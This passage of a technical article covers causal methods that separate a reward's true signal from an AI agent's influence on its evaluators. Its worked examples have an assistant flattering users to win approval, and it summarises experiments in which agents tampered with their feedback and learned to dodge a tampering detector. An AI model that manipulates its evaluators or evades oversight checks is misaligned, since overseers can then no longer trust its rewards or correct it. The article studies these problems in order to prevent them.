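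The setting was also unusually favourable because the researchers knew each user's objective and gave it to the models. An operator with real logs may not know each user's objective, or even which objectives users might have. The failure at a perfect match comes from a lack of overlap, so it would remain however well the operator recorded the confounder.

The other experiment varied the correlation between features of the replies. If truthful replies in the training data are nearly always the ones that follow instructions best, a reward model can't separate users' preference for one quality from their preference for the other. Stronger correlation in training made the models less reliable on pairs where the reply that scored higher on one feature scored lower on the other. This confounding doesn't involve any trait of the user, so recording more about users wouldn't help.

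Asking users why they preferred a reply might reveal which of its features they valued. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* introduces a method that uses each written reason to decide which features should count towards the reward. This can separate correlated features if people know and report their real reasons, but a user won over by flattery may sincerely write that they liked the analysis.

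### When earlier replies create the confounder

In a longer interaction, the assistant can create the differences between users that later confound the logs. Suppose all users start alike, and the assistant flatters a random half of them in its first reply. This leaves 80% of the flattered users warm towards it, compared with 20% of the others. In its second reply, the assistant flatters 80% of the warm users and 20% of the rest. Warm users then approve 90% of the time and the rest 30%, whether or not the second reply flattered them.

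Half of all users are warm by the second turn, so approval in the logs is again 78% after a flattering second reply and 42% after a plain one, and the gap is again spurious. The figures for the first reply are the same, but that gap is a real effect because the assistant chose its first replies at random.

Warmth confounds the second reply with the score, so an analyst has to adjust for it. Warmth also carries the whole effect of the first reply. If the analyst puts both replies and warmth into one regression, the estimated effect of each reply is zero, which is right for the second but wrong for the first. The statistician James Robins introduced a calculation, the *g-formula*, that avoids this by following the order of events. Let w be the user's warmth after the first reply, a₁, and before the second, a₂:

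P(R = 1 | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_w P(R = 1 | a₁, w, a₂) P(w | a₁).

For a flattering first reply, this gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 78%, as it should. To calculate the counterfactual reward, with plain replies as the default, the analyst instead uses the distribution of warmth that follows a plain first reply. However much the assistant flatters, the result is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 42%.

A lasting hidden trait can make the second calculation wrong while leaving the first one right. Suppose again that half of users are lenient and half are strict, and that scores depend only on this trait. Flattery leaves all lenient users and 60% of strict ones warm, while a plain reply leaves 40% of lenient users and no strict ones warm. As before, 80% of users are warm after flattery and 20% after a plain reply. But all the users who are warm after a plain reply are lenient, compared with only five eighths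 of those who are warm after flattery. Approval among warm users is therefore 67.5% after flattery and 90% after a plain reply. Among users who are not warm, it is 30% after flattery and 52.5% after a plain reply.

Within both groups, flattery seems to lower approval by 22.5 points, although it has no effect on anyone's score. The g-formula still gives the correct 60% for both replies, because the errors cancel when it averages over the warmth that each reply produces. The calculation for the counterfactual reward combines approval after flattery with warmth after a plain reply, so the errors no longer cancel, and it gives 0.675 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 37.5% instead of 60%.

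*Off-Policy Evaluation for Sequential Persuasion Process with Unobserved Confounding* (Venkatesh, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2025) models this kind of interaction in general terms. A sender repeatedly signals to a receiver, who acts on a belief about the world. The receiver's new belief depends on the signal, their previous belief, their last action and its reward, and a fixed trait such as trust in AI. The sender sees neither the belief nor the trait, yet both affect how the receiver responds to every later signal. The goal is to predict from old logs how well a different signalling strategy would have worked, a task known as *off-policy evaluation*.

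### Adjusting for what the log records

The simplest remedy is to compare only cases that are alike in whatever led to the choice of reply. If X is the recorded context, the adjustment formula is

E[R | do(a)] = Σ_x E[R | a, X = x] P(X = x).

This requires that, within each context, nothing hidden affects both the reply and the score. The log doesn't have to contain the hidden trait. Suppose 90% of lenient users and 10% of strict users write warm messages, and the assistant flatters in 87.5% of its replies to warm messages and 12.5% of its replies to curt ones. Lenient users are then flattered 80% of the time and strict users 20%, as before. Among users who wrote warmly, 84% approve whether or not the assistant flattered them, and among those who wrote curtly, 36% do. Half of all messages are warm, so the formula gives 60% for both replies without any record of who was lenient.

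A language model computes its reply from the text it receives and random numbers. If the operator stores all of that text, including any system instructions and memory of earlier sessions, the user's hidden traits can affect the choice of reply only through the logged text. This is an advantage over medical records, where a doctor may act on an impression without recording it.

Frauen and colleagues nonetheless call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for such an adjustment. They are discussing *routing*, where a system chooses which of several models answers a query and may send harder queries to larger models. The answer depends largely on how complete the record is and who made the choice. If users can pick the model, ask for another reply or decide which replies to rate, their traits can affect the data in ways the stored text may not capture.

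An incomplete record leaves some of the bias in place. Suppose the assistant recognises lenient users from a memory that the log omits, and flatters 80% of them and 20% of strict users regardless of what they write. Adjusting for message tone then gives 68% for flattery and 52% for plain replies. The spurious gap shrinks from 36 points to 17 but does not disappear, because among users who wrote equally warmly, the flattered ones are still more likely to be lenient. Lin and colleagues note that researchers rarely know the full set of confounders, particularly for text.

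The other difficulty is that the data may lack overlap. If the assistant flattered everyone who wrote warmly, the log would not show how such users score a plain reply. A long prompt may also occur only once, so the analyst has to summarise prompts by a few features and may leave out the one that matters. An operator who still has the old model can avoid some of this summarising by running it on the stored context again, say 100 times, and counting how many replies are flattering. This estimates the probability of flattery in that context, and the analyst can then weight each logged score by the inverse of the probability of the kind of reply that was scored. The weighting doesn't help in contexts where the probability of flattery is zero or one.

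This recovers only ordinary effects. To recover the counterfactual reward, the analyst also has to group users by any trait that links soundness to attitude, such as how well they document their plans. The stored message may be enough for this grouping.

### Proxy variables

If the log doesn't contain enough information to adjust for the hidden trait, it may still contain two imperfect clues to it, called proxies. *Proximal causal inference* uses these proxies without trying to infer any individual user's trait.

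In the example of the assistant with the unlogged memory, adjusting for tone left a gap of 17 points. The tone of the message is one proxy for leniency. For a second proxy, suppose each user rated an unrelated service before first using the assistant, and that 80% of lenient users but only 40% of strict ones rated it well. The log would then contain the following data.

| Reply | Message | Rated the other service well | Approved of the reply |
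|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Warm | 79% | 88% |
| Flattering | Curt | 52% | 48% |
| Plain | Warm | 68% | 72% |
| Plain | Curt | 41% | 32% |

For both flattering and plain replies, each one-point change in the share of users who rated the other service well goes with a 1.5-point change in approval. Among flattered users with warm messages, 79% rated the other service well and 88% approved of the reply. Among all users, 60% rated the other service well, which is 19 points lower, so approval of flattering replies in the whole population would be about 28 points lower, or 60%. The same calculation for plain replies also gives 60%.

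The general method looks for a *bridge function* h that turns the earlier rating, V, into a prediction of the reward. For each reply a and message tone m, it must satisfy

E[R | a, m] = Σ_v h(v, a) P(V = v | a, m).

The average reward is then Σ_v h(v, a) P(V = v). In the example, h is 1.2 for a good earlier rating and −0.3 for a bad one, which gives 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 60%. These values can lie outside the range from 0 to 1 because h is a calculation tool, not a probability of approval.

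The method needs three conditions. First, given the reply and the user's leniency, the tone of the message must be unrelated to the score. Second, the earlier rating must not depend on the assistant's reply and, given leniency, must be unrelated to the tone. Third, that rating must vary enough with leniency to distinguish between the types of user. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) uses the general version of the third condition, known as *completeness*, which researchers also commonly assume for instruments.

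Feedback data could meet these conditions when the confounder is a stable trait, but they are harder to meet when it is a mood. A user who is irritable today may write curtly and also score harshly, so tone predicts the score even after accounting for the user's lasting leniency. A rating from last month does not reflect today's mood, and earlier ratings of the *same* assistant cannot be used instead because its earlier replies may have influenced them.

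Weak proxies make the result sensitive to measurement error. If 62% of lenient users and 58% of strict ones had rated the other service well, an error of one point in the measured rate would move the answer by 15 points of approval instead of 1.5. Conversations seem to reveal some traits only weakly. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, to infer seven demographic traits from chat histories, it did better than always guessing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. Leniency may be easier or harder to detect than these traits.

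In sequential problems, observations from different times can serve as the proxies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method by Bennett and Kallus that uses earlier clinical observations as one proxy for a patient's hidden state and current observations as the other. The method ranked treatment policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases where naive methods failed. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) similarly uses proxies to correct estimated rewards when a hidden context affects both the logged actions and their results.

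In a conversation, the corresponding proxies would be the user's previous and current messages. They would work only if, given the user's present state of mind, the previous message carried no further information about the current one. Users constantly refer back to what they have written, so the analyst would have to treat the content of the conversation as part of the recorded context and use something narrower, such as tone, as the proxy.

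Venkatesh and colleagues prove that proxies identify the reward of a new persuasion strategy if there is an observation from before the interaction began and certain matrices of conditional probabilities are invertible. Both conditions are hard to meet in their own model. They propose using every receiver's uniform starting belief as the early observation, but a value that is the same for everyone can't help distinguish one receiver from another. An invertible matrix must also be square, which requires the hidden state to have as many possible values as the observation. The state in their model has more, because it consists of the observation plus the receiver's belief and trait. An operator would do better to give users a short questionnaire before the first conversation, provided the answers are detailed enough to separate the types of user that matter.

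### Instruments

An *instrument* is something that changes which reply users get but is otherwise unrelated to their scores. In an example from *Dual Instrumental Method for Confounded Kernelized Bandits* (2022), customer sentiment affects both a product's price and its sales, so simply comparing prices and sales is misleading. Fuel costs affect sales only through the price, so changes in sales that follow changes in fuel costs reveal the effect of the price.

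For the assistant, the instrument could be a software update that reaches some users earlier than others for technical reasons. Suppose the new version flatters 70% of its users and the old version 30%. If the update is unrelated to what kind of people the users are, the effect of flattery is

(difference in approval between the versions) / (difference in the rate of flattery).

In the lenient/strict example, the approval rate is 60% with either version, so the estimate is 0/0.4 = 0, which is correct. The estimate doesn't require measuring leniency or a proxy for it.

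The operator can check from the log that the update changes the rate of flattery. The other conditions are harder to establish. If the new version went first to enthusiasts, the update is related to users' traits. If the new version also gives more accurate answers, the update affects approval through accuracy as well as flattery. If better accuracy raised approval by 4 points, the formula would divide those points by 0.4 and give a flattery effect of 10 points.

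Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using randomly assigned response templates as an instrument in reward modelling, to estimate the effect of a reply's quality without the influence of surface features. The templates would set a reply's format independently of its content, and random assignment would make them independent of users' traits. But the problem Fokoué describes is that ratings respond to surface features such as length and bullet points, so a template that changes the format would affect ratings directly, which an instrument must not do. The article doesn't test the proposal.

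*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information* (2022) allows the instrument to affect the outcome directly. It studies a person and a machine taking turns, where the person guides the machine and the machine has private information that the log omits. It identifies the effects of both the action and the instrument by assuming particular equations for how they affect the outcome. An operator would therefore have to defend those equations instead of the assumption that the instrument has no direct effect.

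When flattery works better on some users than on others, and the update never makes the assistant less flattering to anyone, the simple ratio gives the average effect for just those users whom the assistant flattered only because of the update. It excludes users whom both versions would have flattered, who may be the most lenient.

In longer interactions, the instrument must stay valid over time. *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (2022) requires that the instrument affect the reward only through the state and the action, and that the hidden confounder average zero for each value of the instrument. A software update might satisfy these conditions in a user's first conversation. A month later, the flattering version may have driven away some strict users, and those who remain will be more lenient than the users of the old version. The operator could avoid this by analysing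 everyone assigned to each version, but users who have left no longer give scores.

Frauen and colleagues cite a proposal to use instrumental variables against confounding in preference training. When the standard assumptions fail, they recommend sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Even a perfect instrument for replies would estimate only the total effect of flattery, including its influence on the user. To isolate that influence, the operator would need something else that shifts the user's attitude without changing the reply, but most things that improve users' moods also change what they write to the assistant, which can change the reply.

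## What can randomised feedback supply?

An operator who runs the assistant can choose the reply at random, choose its evaluator at random, or change what the evaluator sees of the reply, without having to search old logs for an instrument. Each design breaks a different link between the agent and its reward, so each measures a different quantity.

### Randomising the action

If a coin decides whether the assistant praises a user, the spurious gap in the logs of lenient and strict users disappears, but real influence remains, because users still read the praise. Such a trial measures the average of R(1) − R(0), which has two parts:

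R(1) − R(0) = [R(1, Z(1)) − R(1, Z(0))] + [R(1, Z(0)) − R(0, Z(0))].

The two bracketed terms are the gain from influence, which averages 30 points in the original example, and the effect of the changed work, which averages −16. The trial shows only their sum, 14 points.

A different split between praise's effect on the work and its influence on users can produce the same total. Suppose praise did no harm to the work, so 70% of assessments were sound either way, and it left two thirds of users well disposed. The trial would again show 90% approval after praise and 76% after a plain assessment. But all 14 points would now come from influence, and the counterfactual reward of praise would be 76% instead of 60%. An operator who also records soundness or attitude can separate these two cases with the one-step formulas, if the cross-world assumption behind them holds. An agent trained on the trial's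 approval rates would learn to praise in both cases.

### Randomising who scores the reply

Random assignment of evaluators changes who judges a reply without changing how the assistant chooses it. In the earlier example, lenient users received most of the flattery. If the operator sends each reply to a randomly drawn user, half of the people scoring either kind of reply are lenient, and both kinds earn 60%. The operator can also do this with old conversations, without running the assistant again.

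The design identifies the average score that a random member of the pool would give, which depends on who is in the pool. In the original example, suppose that praise addressed to one user has no effect on another who reads it. In a pool of users who have had only plain assessments, 20% are well disposed, so a praised reply earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. In a pool of users whom the assistant has already praised, 80% are well disposed, and the same reply earns 90%. Random assignment can't undo influence that has reached the whole pool, so finding evaluators whom the agent has never influenced is a separate task.

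Even with the first pool, the 60% is the natural shifts reward, which averages over evaluators regardless of whose plan each one scores. The counterfactual reward is 50% in the population where users who are well disposed anyway always get a sound assessment after praise. Randomly assigned scorers would still produce 60%, because the assignment separates each user's goodwill from that user's own plan.

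Random assignment also doesn't change the prompts, which can still bias the scores. If the assistant flatters people who write warmly, and strangers enjoy reading warm conversations, flattering replies will score better for a reason unrelated to flattery. Strangers may also know too little about a business to recognise an unsound assessment of it.

### Changing what the evaluator perceives

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes an experiment that measures a nested counterfactual directly. Government auditors suspect that software that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect speed, because pedestrians and other drivers react to a red car. The auditors therefore want the ticket rate for cars that look red but move as they would have if they were blue. If Y is the ticket and Z is speeding, this rate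 is the average of Y(red, Z(blue)), which has the same form as R(1, Z(0)).

Lending drivers cars of random colours may not be enough to identify this quantity, because an obstacle in the road, for example, could affect both the car's speed and how the software reads the video. The auditors therefore take footage of blue cars and recolour the cars red. The software receives red pixels, but the speed is still that of a blue car with the same driver and the same obstacle. The ticket rate for the edited footage is the target quantity for drivers of blue cars. It is also the target for all drivers if nothing hidden affects both the choice of colour and either the speeding or the ticket. Otherwise, the auditors can assign the cars at random before filming.

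Raghavan and Bareinboim call this *counterfactual randomisation*. The experimenter randomises the value of a variable that one downstream mechanism receives, while other mechanisms receive the original value. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated a version of the audit with hidden confounding, drawing 10,000 samples from each available distribution. Ordinary observations and experiments left a range of possible answers, which data from counterfactual randomisation narrowed to the true value, 0.686.

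In another example, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for a scholarship. It wants to know whether an applicant who was admitted but refused the scholarship would still have been refused it if the scholarship model had perceived a different race. The college can find out by giving each model its own copy of the CV with its own name. An ordinary experiment, which changes the name for both models at once, can't answer the question. In 1,000 simulations, about half of the classifiers trained with penalties from the ordinary experiment still discriminated by more than the 5% threshold, while those trained with the counterfactual measure nearly always met it.

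For the assistant, the operator would intercept a reply that contains praise and delete the praise before the user reads it. The assessment stays as the assistant wrote it, so its soundness is S(1). The user sees no praise, so their attitude is Z(0). The approval rate for these edited replies is the average counterfactual reward of praise, 60%. The operator can also make the opposite edit, adding praise to an assessment that the assistant wrote without it. In the original example, the four combinations have the following approval rates.

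| | User sees no praise | User sees praise |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment written without praise | 76% | 94% |
| Assessment written with praise | 60% | 90% |

An ordinary trial gives only the 76% and the 90%. The other two cells show that the influence of praise adds 18 points when the work is better and 30 when it is worse.

Unlike the one-step formulas, the edit doesn't require soundness and attitude to be independent across worlds. In the population where those formulas gave 60% and the true value was 50%, edited replies would earn 50%, because each user would score the assessment of their own plan while in their own default attitude. With 1,000 edited replies, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points.

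### What the edit has to get right

The recolouring works because the pixels contain everything the software can learn about the car's colour. Raghavan and Bareinboim call such a variable a *counterfactual mediator*. Praise is rarely so easy to separate from the rest of a reply. An assistant that has just praised a user's judgement may go on to write "as you rightly saw", or may put its criticism more gently. If the operator leaves these traces in, the user still perceives some praise. If the operator rewrites the whole reply, the soundness of the assessment may change too, and the score no longer applies to the assessment that the assistant wrote.

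The edit must also affect approval only by making the reply plain. A visible gap in the reply, or a delay while somebody edits it, could irritate a user who would not be irritated by a real plain reply. An operator can test for this by applying a harmless edit to some plain replies and checking that their approval rate stays at 76%.

The experimenter has to intervene on a direct input to the mechanism in question. If praise changes the user's attitude only by prompting a friendlier exchange, the experimenter would have to edit the reply that started the exchange, because they can't adjust the attitude directly. Choosing where to edit therefore requires a causal graph, and a mistake in the graph can make a well-run experiment measure the wrong quantity.

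### One pass through each mechanism

Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a case can pass through each causal mechanism at most once. Even if a user's first impression of the praise faded, the user would have changed by then and would in effect be a new case.

This gives a simple test of which counterfactuals an experiment can sample. One first lists every variable the target depends on and the setting each one needs. If any variable appears under two different settings, no experiment can produce the required combination. Otherwise, an experimenter who can separately randomise every input to every mechanism can sample the target. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, apply the same idea to nested counterfactuals, which pass if every term passes once the nesting is removed. In the assistant's original graph, R(1, Z(0)) needs soundness under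 praise, attitude under plain assessment, and a reward that receives those two values. The target passes because each variable appears only once.

The audit of one logged conversation fails the test because the user's attitude appears under both actions. Even from edited replies, the auditor could not tell whether the earlier answer of 25% or the rival answer of 20% was correct.

In their 2026 paper, Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that if a counterfactual fails the test, and so lies outside the physically samplable class, no graph makes it identifiable, even with data on every counterfactual that experiments can sample. Lower in the causal hierarchy, by contrast, a graph can make up for missing data. The theorem covers acyclic models whose observed variables take finitely many values, and it assumes nothing about the form of the functions. The additive scoring and monotonicity in earlier sections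 are assumptions about that form, so they can still produce a single answer.

One can infer from this test, though the paper doesn't state it, that counterfactual randomisation can't identify the target when a multi-step reward process has a recanting witness. In the earlier example, the follow-up depends on the soundness of the first assessment, S, as it is under praise, while the user's later attitude depends on S as it would be under plain assessment. After unnesting, the target therefore contains both S(1) and S(0), which puts it outside the class to which the theorem limits identification.

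The earlier two-model example confirms this without the theorem. If an operator showed the user one assessment and based the follow-up on another, in any combination, the results would be the same in both models, because the models differ only in how they pair S(0) with S(1). The counterfactual reward of praise would still be 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

The one-pass rule is stricter for people than for programs. The operator can reuse the assistant's stored random numbers to obtain both S(0) and S(1) for the same business plan, then show the user the plain version and build the follow-up on the other. This solves the recanting-witness problem when the witness is the assistant's own first output. It doesn't work once the witness includes something the user wrote in response, because the operator would then need the same user's response to two different conversations.

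### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Another design randomises which action the feedback is about. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn from *approval*, a score for how good an action would be in the current state, including its long-term consequences. Because the score already includes those consequences, the agent maximises only the next score.

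If the evaluator scored each proposed action before the agent carried it out, the action could not corrupt its own score, but the agent would have to wait for the evaluator at every step. *Decoupled approval* has a similar effect without the wait. In each state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out the first, a, asks for approval of the second, k, and adjusts its policy according to the score for k.

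The guarantee requires corruption of a particular form. Let δ(s, k) be the evaluator's true approval of k. Carrying out a leads to a new state s′, which adds an amount c(s′) to whatever score the evaluator gives. The agent observes

δ(s, k) + c(s′).

The amount may be large and may depend on what the agent did, but it must not depend on which action the agent asked about.

Suppose users give numerical scores instead of a thumbs up. Their true approval is 60 for praise and 76 for plain assessment, but carrying out praise adds 30 to the next score, whichever action that score is for. An agent that always asks about the action it has just taken receives 90 for praise and 76 for plain assessment, so it learns to praise. If the agent instead praises half of the time and chooses which action to ask about independently of the one it has just taken, praise raises the scores for both actions by 15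 on average. The agent then receives an average of 75 for praise and 91 for plain assessment, which preserves the true 16-point difference.

The general argument concerns the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy's parameters. On average the update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The corruption term splits into a product because s′ depends on a, and a is independent of k. The last factor is zero:

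E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ_k π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0.

So the expected update is the same as without corruption. If the agent asks about its own action, then k = a, so s′ depends on k and the product no longer factorises. The corruption cancels only on average, so a large corruption can still make individual updates noisy.

The data still don't identify the level of approval. Suppose true approval were 70 and 86 instead of 60 and 76, and the corruption were 20 after praise and −10 after plain assessment. All four combinations of action and question would produce the same scores as before. In general, adding any constant to every approval in a state and subtracting it from the corruption leaves the data unchanged. Uesato and colleagues prove that their Q-learning version, which estimates a value for each action, recovers the *differences* in approval between actions.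 These differences are enough to choose the best action in a state, but not to tell whether a conversation went well or to compare one conversation with another.

An operator could fix the level by declaring that one action leaves the feedback uncorrupted. The definition of the counterfactual reward does this by making the default action the standard. After the assistant has given a plain assessment, users score praise at 60 and plain assessment at 76. These scores are counterfactual rewards even if the corruption isn't additive, provided that users can judge a reply they have not received and that earlier praise has not already changed the users.

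### When the corruption is not additive

Thumbs-up ratings violate the assumption. In the table of edited replies, praise adds 30 points to the rating of one kind of assessment and 18 to the other. Suppose users score descriptions of both kinds while still influenced by the assistant's actual reply. If the assistant praises half of the time, praise averages 75% and plain assessment 85%. Decoupled training still moves the assistant away from praise, but the gap is 10 points instead of 16.

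The more serious exception is what Uesato and colleagues call a *self-aggrandizing action*, which raises the score specifically for questions about itself. Suppose that receiving praise persuades users that praise is good practice, adding 40 points to their approval of praise and none to their approval of plain assessment. If the assistant praises with probability p, the average score for praise is 60 + 40p, against 76 for plain assessment. Training removes the habit if p starts below 40% and reinforces it if p starts above. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that the guarantee might still hold if such actions are rare enough at each step.

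The question itself can also influence an evaluator. To ask a user whether a flattering reply would be good, the operator may have to show them the flattery, and the corruption then depends on k. A neutral description such as "praise the user first" avoids this, but tells the user less about the reply. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that people find it harder to score actions the agent doesn't take, because they have to imagine the consequences.

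### The experiments of 2020 and later

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and taking the large apple ends the episode. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They trained a network on the true rewards to produce the approval scores.

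| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

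Most of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. An agent that maximises only the next score has no reason to seek out the blocks, and the approval agents tampered only when they came across blocks on the way to apples. Decoupling then cut the tampering rate for policy gradients from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The results are averages over two training runs, and tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the ordinary agents.

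The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every episode with tampering when the researchers tested it on a separate agent. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes.

Later work has mostly taken up the approval half of the idea. *MONA* (2025) also trains agents to maximise immediate approval, so that foresight comes from the overseer. According to the paper, the benefit depends on how the overseer arrives at the score. If the overseer plays out the whole plan in the real environment and bases approval on the final reward, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the finding that agents trained with MONA avoid a reward hack that agents learn under ordinary training, but the MONA agents were less capable when approval came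 from a learned model instead of a perfect overseer.

Ordinary agents still take simple shortcuts. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) trained agents on an intrinsic reward, which a program computes from the agent's own experience, in a task with a locked door. Without a free reset action, 20 of 20 training runs solved the task. With one, only 4 did, and in the logs examined the agents typically used it more than 45 times per episode. The paper labels the behaviour "wireheading-like" but describes its test, which is based on how often the action is used, as weak because long failed episodes leave time for many uses.

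### Recording the intended choice first

An ordinary trial replaces the agent's intended choice with a random one. If the operator records the intended choice before the coin flip, the trial also shows how each action works when the agent intended a different one.

Raghavan and Bareinboim's 2026 paper gives an example, with invented figures, of a programme for people with addictions. An experienced officer chooses 85% of participants for intensive counselling. Of those chosen, 15% recover within six months, compared with 35% of the rest. In a randomised trial, 22.5% recover with counselling and 60.5% without it, so the best single rule for all participants is to counsel nobody.

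The officer then writes down a decision for each participant before the actual assignment. The recovery rate is 65% both for participants the officer would have sent to counselling but who don't receive it, and for those the officer would not have sent but who do. Doing the opposite of what the officer intended therefore gives an overall recovery rate of 65%, which beats both the officer's judgement and the best single rule. The officer's intention is informative because it reflects something about participants that the records don't contain.

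The same design would reveal the information about users that the earlier version of the assistant relied on. It intended to praise 80% of them and left out those who would stay neutral whatever it did. If its intention were recorded and its action randomised, approval would be as follows.

| Assistant's intention | Approval after praise | Approval after plain assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 100% | 77.5% |
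| Plain assessment | 50% | 70% |

Praise raises approval among the users the assistant picked for praise and lowers it among the others, which is evidence that the assistant was selecting users it could win over. Recording the assistant's intention works for any number of actions, unlike the earlier calculation of the 77.5% by subtraction.

When the agent is a program, the operator can generate and store its reply before flipping the coin that decides what to send. Asking a language model what it intends to do is less reliable, since its answer may not match what it would have done. If users can choose between two versions of the assistant, the operator can also ask which they want and then assign one at random, which separates the effect of the version from the traits of the people who prefer it. But asking can change what users want, and those who don't get the version they asked for may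 score it harshly for that reason.

Recording intentions doesn't remove influence on the evaluator, so the 100% in the table still includes everything that praise gains by changing users' attitudes. The operator would have to combine the recorded intention with edited replies to find the counterfactual reward for each group.

### Using these experiments to choose actions

An agent can also use such experiments to earn more. Raghavan and Bareinboim's 2025 paper describes a person who wants to limit their time on a social media platform that exploits their habits. Each evening the person chooses between a phone and a computer. In the model, following their inclination keeps them within their limit 65% of the time, and choosing a device by experiment raises this to 70%. Choosing the device that works best for that evening's inclination gives 75%. The best strategy, which reaches 80%, is to note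 the inclination, log in on a random device to see which advertisements appear, and use both the inclination and the advertisements to decide which device to use for the evening.

The November 2026 paper *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* extends this to *bandits*, problems where an agent repeatedly picks an action and observes its reward. In its example, a reporting interface can give the physician and the AI different accounts of the same patient. The best such action is never worse than the best ordinary intervention, because giving both the same account has the same effect as an ordinary intervention. The number of possible actions grows quickly, so the paper develops algorithms that discard redundant and inferior actions while keeping at least one optimal one. It also corrects the graphs and replaces the experimental results of an earlier version.

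That guarantee concerns observed reward, which is the wrong target if the agent can influence its evaluator. In the table of edited replies, the best ordinary action earns 90%. An agent that could also choose what the user sees would earn 94% by writing the assessment plainly and adding the praise afterwards. Its work would be better than that of an assistant that simply praises, but it would influence just as many users. To measure the counterfactual reward, the operator has to keep control of what the evaluator sees and hold it at the default.

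## What can held-out feedback supply?

Praise a user has read over the past month can still influence their rating of today's reply, even if the operator deletes the praise from that reply. To score the agent without that accumulated influence, the operator needs *held-out feedback*, meaning feedback from evaluators, or copies of a reward function, that the agent has had no chance to influence beforehand.

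### The combination missing from the logs

Suppose the operator trains a version of the assistant on thumbs up, gives it to a random half of users and leaves the rest with the default assistant. After a month, 80% of the trained assistant's assessments are sound, compared with 70% of the default assistant's. The trained assistant has also learned to praise, and 60% of its users are well disposed, compared with 20% of the default assistant's users. As before, well-disposed users approve of everything and neutral users approve only of sound assessments. Suppose for now that attitudes change over weeks, so a single reply doesn't affect them. The operator could then show either assistant's output to either group of users.

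| | Untouched evaluators | Influenced evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant's output | 76% | 88% |
| Trained assistant's output | 84% | 92% |

The trained assistant's counterfactual reward is 84%. Ordinary logs contain only the 76% and 92% figures, because each assistant's replies go only to its own users.

Training raised approval by 16 points, of which better work accounts for 8 (84 − 76) and influence for the other 8 (92 − 84). Counting influence first would attribute 12 points to it (88 − 76) and only 4 to better work, because sounder assessments do little to raise approval among users who approve of everything. Better work is counted first here because the counterfactual reward is the approval that untouched evaluators would give the work.

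As in the trial of praise, other splits fit the same data. If only 60% of the trained assistant's assessments were sound but 80% of its users were well disposed, the users would still approve 92% of the time, while untouched evaluators would approve only 68%.

The data lack overlap because the logs never include an untouched evaluator's rating of the trained assistant's output, however long they grow. The one-step formula addresses this by substituting the trained assistant's neutral users for the default assistant's neutral users. If a month of praise has also made the trained assistant's neutral users less attentive, they are poor substitutes, and the operator has to show the trained assistant's output to untouched evaluators.

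The formula multiplies the evaluators' average score in each condition, E[R | do(a, z)], by that condition's probability under the default policy, P(z | do(ā)). Sources of held-out feedback differ in which of these two factors they supply.

### Re-scoring with a frozen copy

Suppose the evaluator is a reward model that engineers update every week on users' feedback. The operator can keep the version from before deployment and run it on the replies that the latest version has scored. If the average score is 92 from the latest version and 84 from the old one, the 8-point difference must come from the change in the reward model, because the replies are identical. The operator also gets this difference for each reply, which no comparison between groups of people can provide.

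A frozen copy of the reward model supplies the scoring factor for one known condition, but it doesn't show which condition the model would be in now under the default policy, since ordinary updates would have changed it too. Farquhar and colleagues recommend holding delicate state at its recorded value only as a last resort, when designers can record it and expect it to change little. The operator could instead train a second reward model alongside the main one, using feedback only from users of the default assistant, and re-score the replies with the second model.

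A person can't be reset to an earlier state. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, and the increase was steeper for the sycophantic one. The researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation, so the participants themselves must have carried the effect over. Their other ratings after each session, such as mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly.

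Re-scoring also fails to remove influence that has already changed what happened. Everitt and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a private reward function. In the earlier two-turn conversation, a frozen copy of a neutral evaluator would still give the assistant the 30 points it gained from accounts that users shared only because of praise. To remove those points, the operator would have to replay the conversation with the accounts withheld, which is possible with a simulated user but not with a real one.

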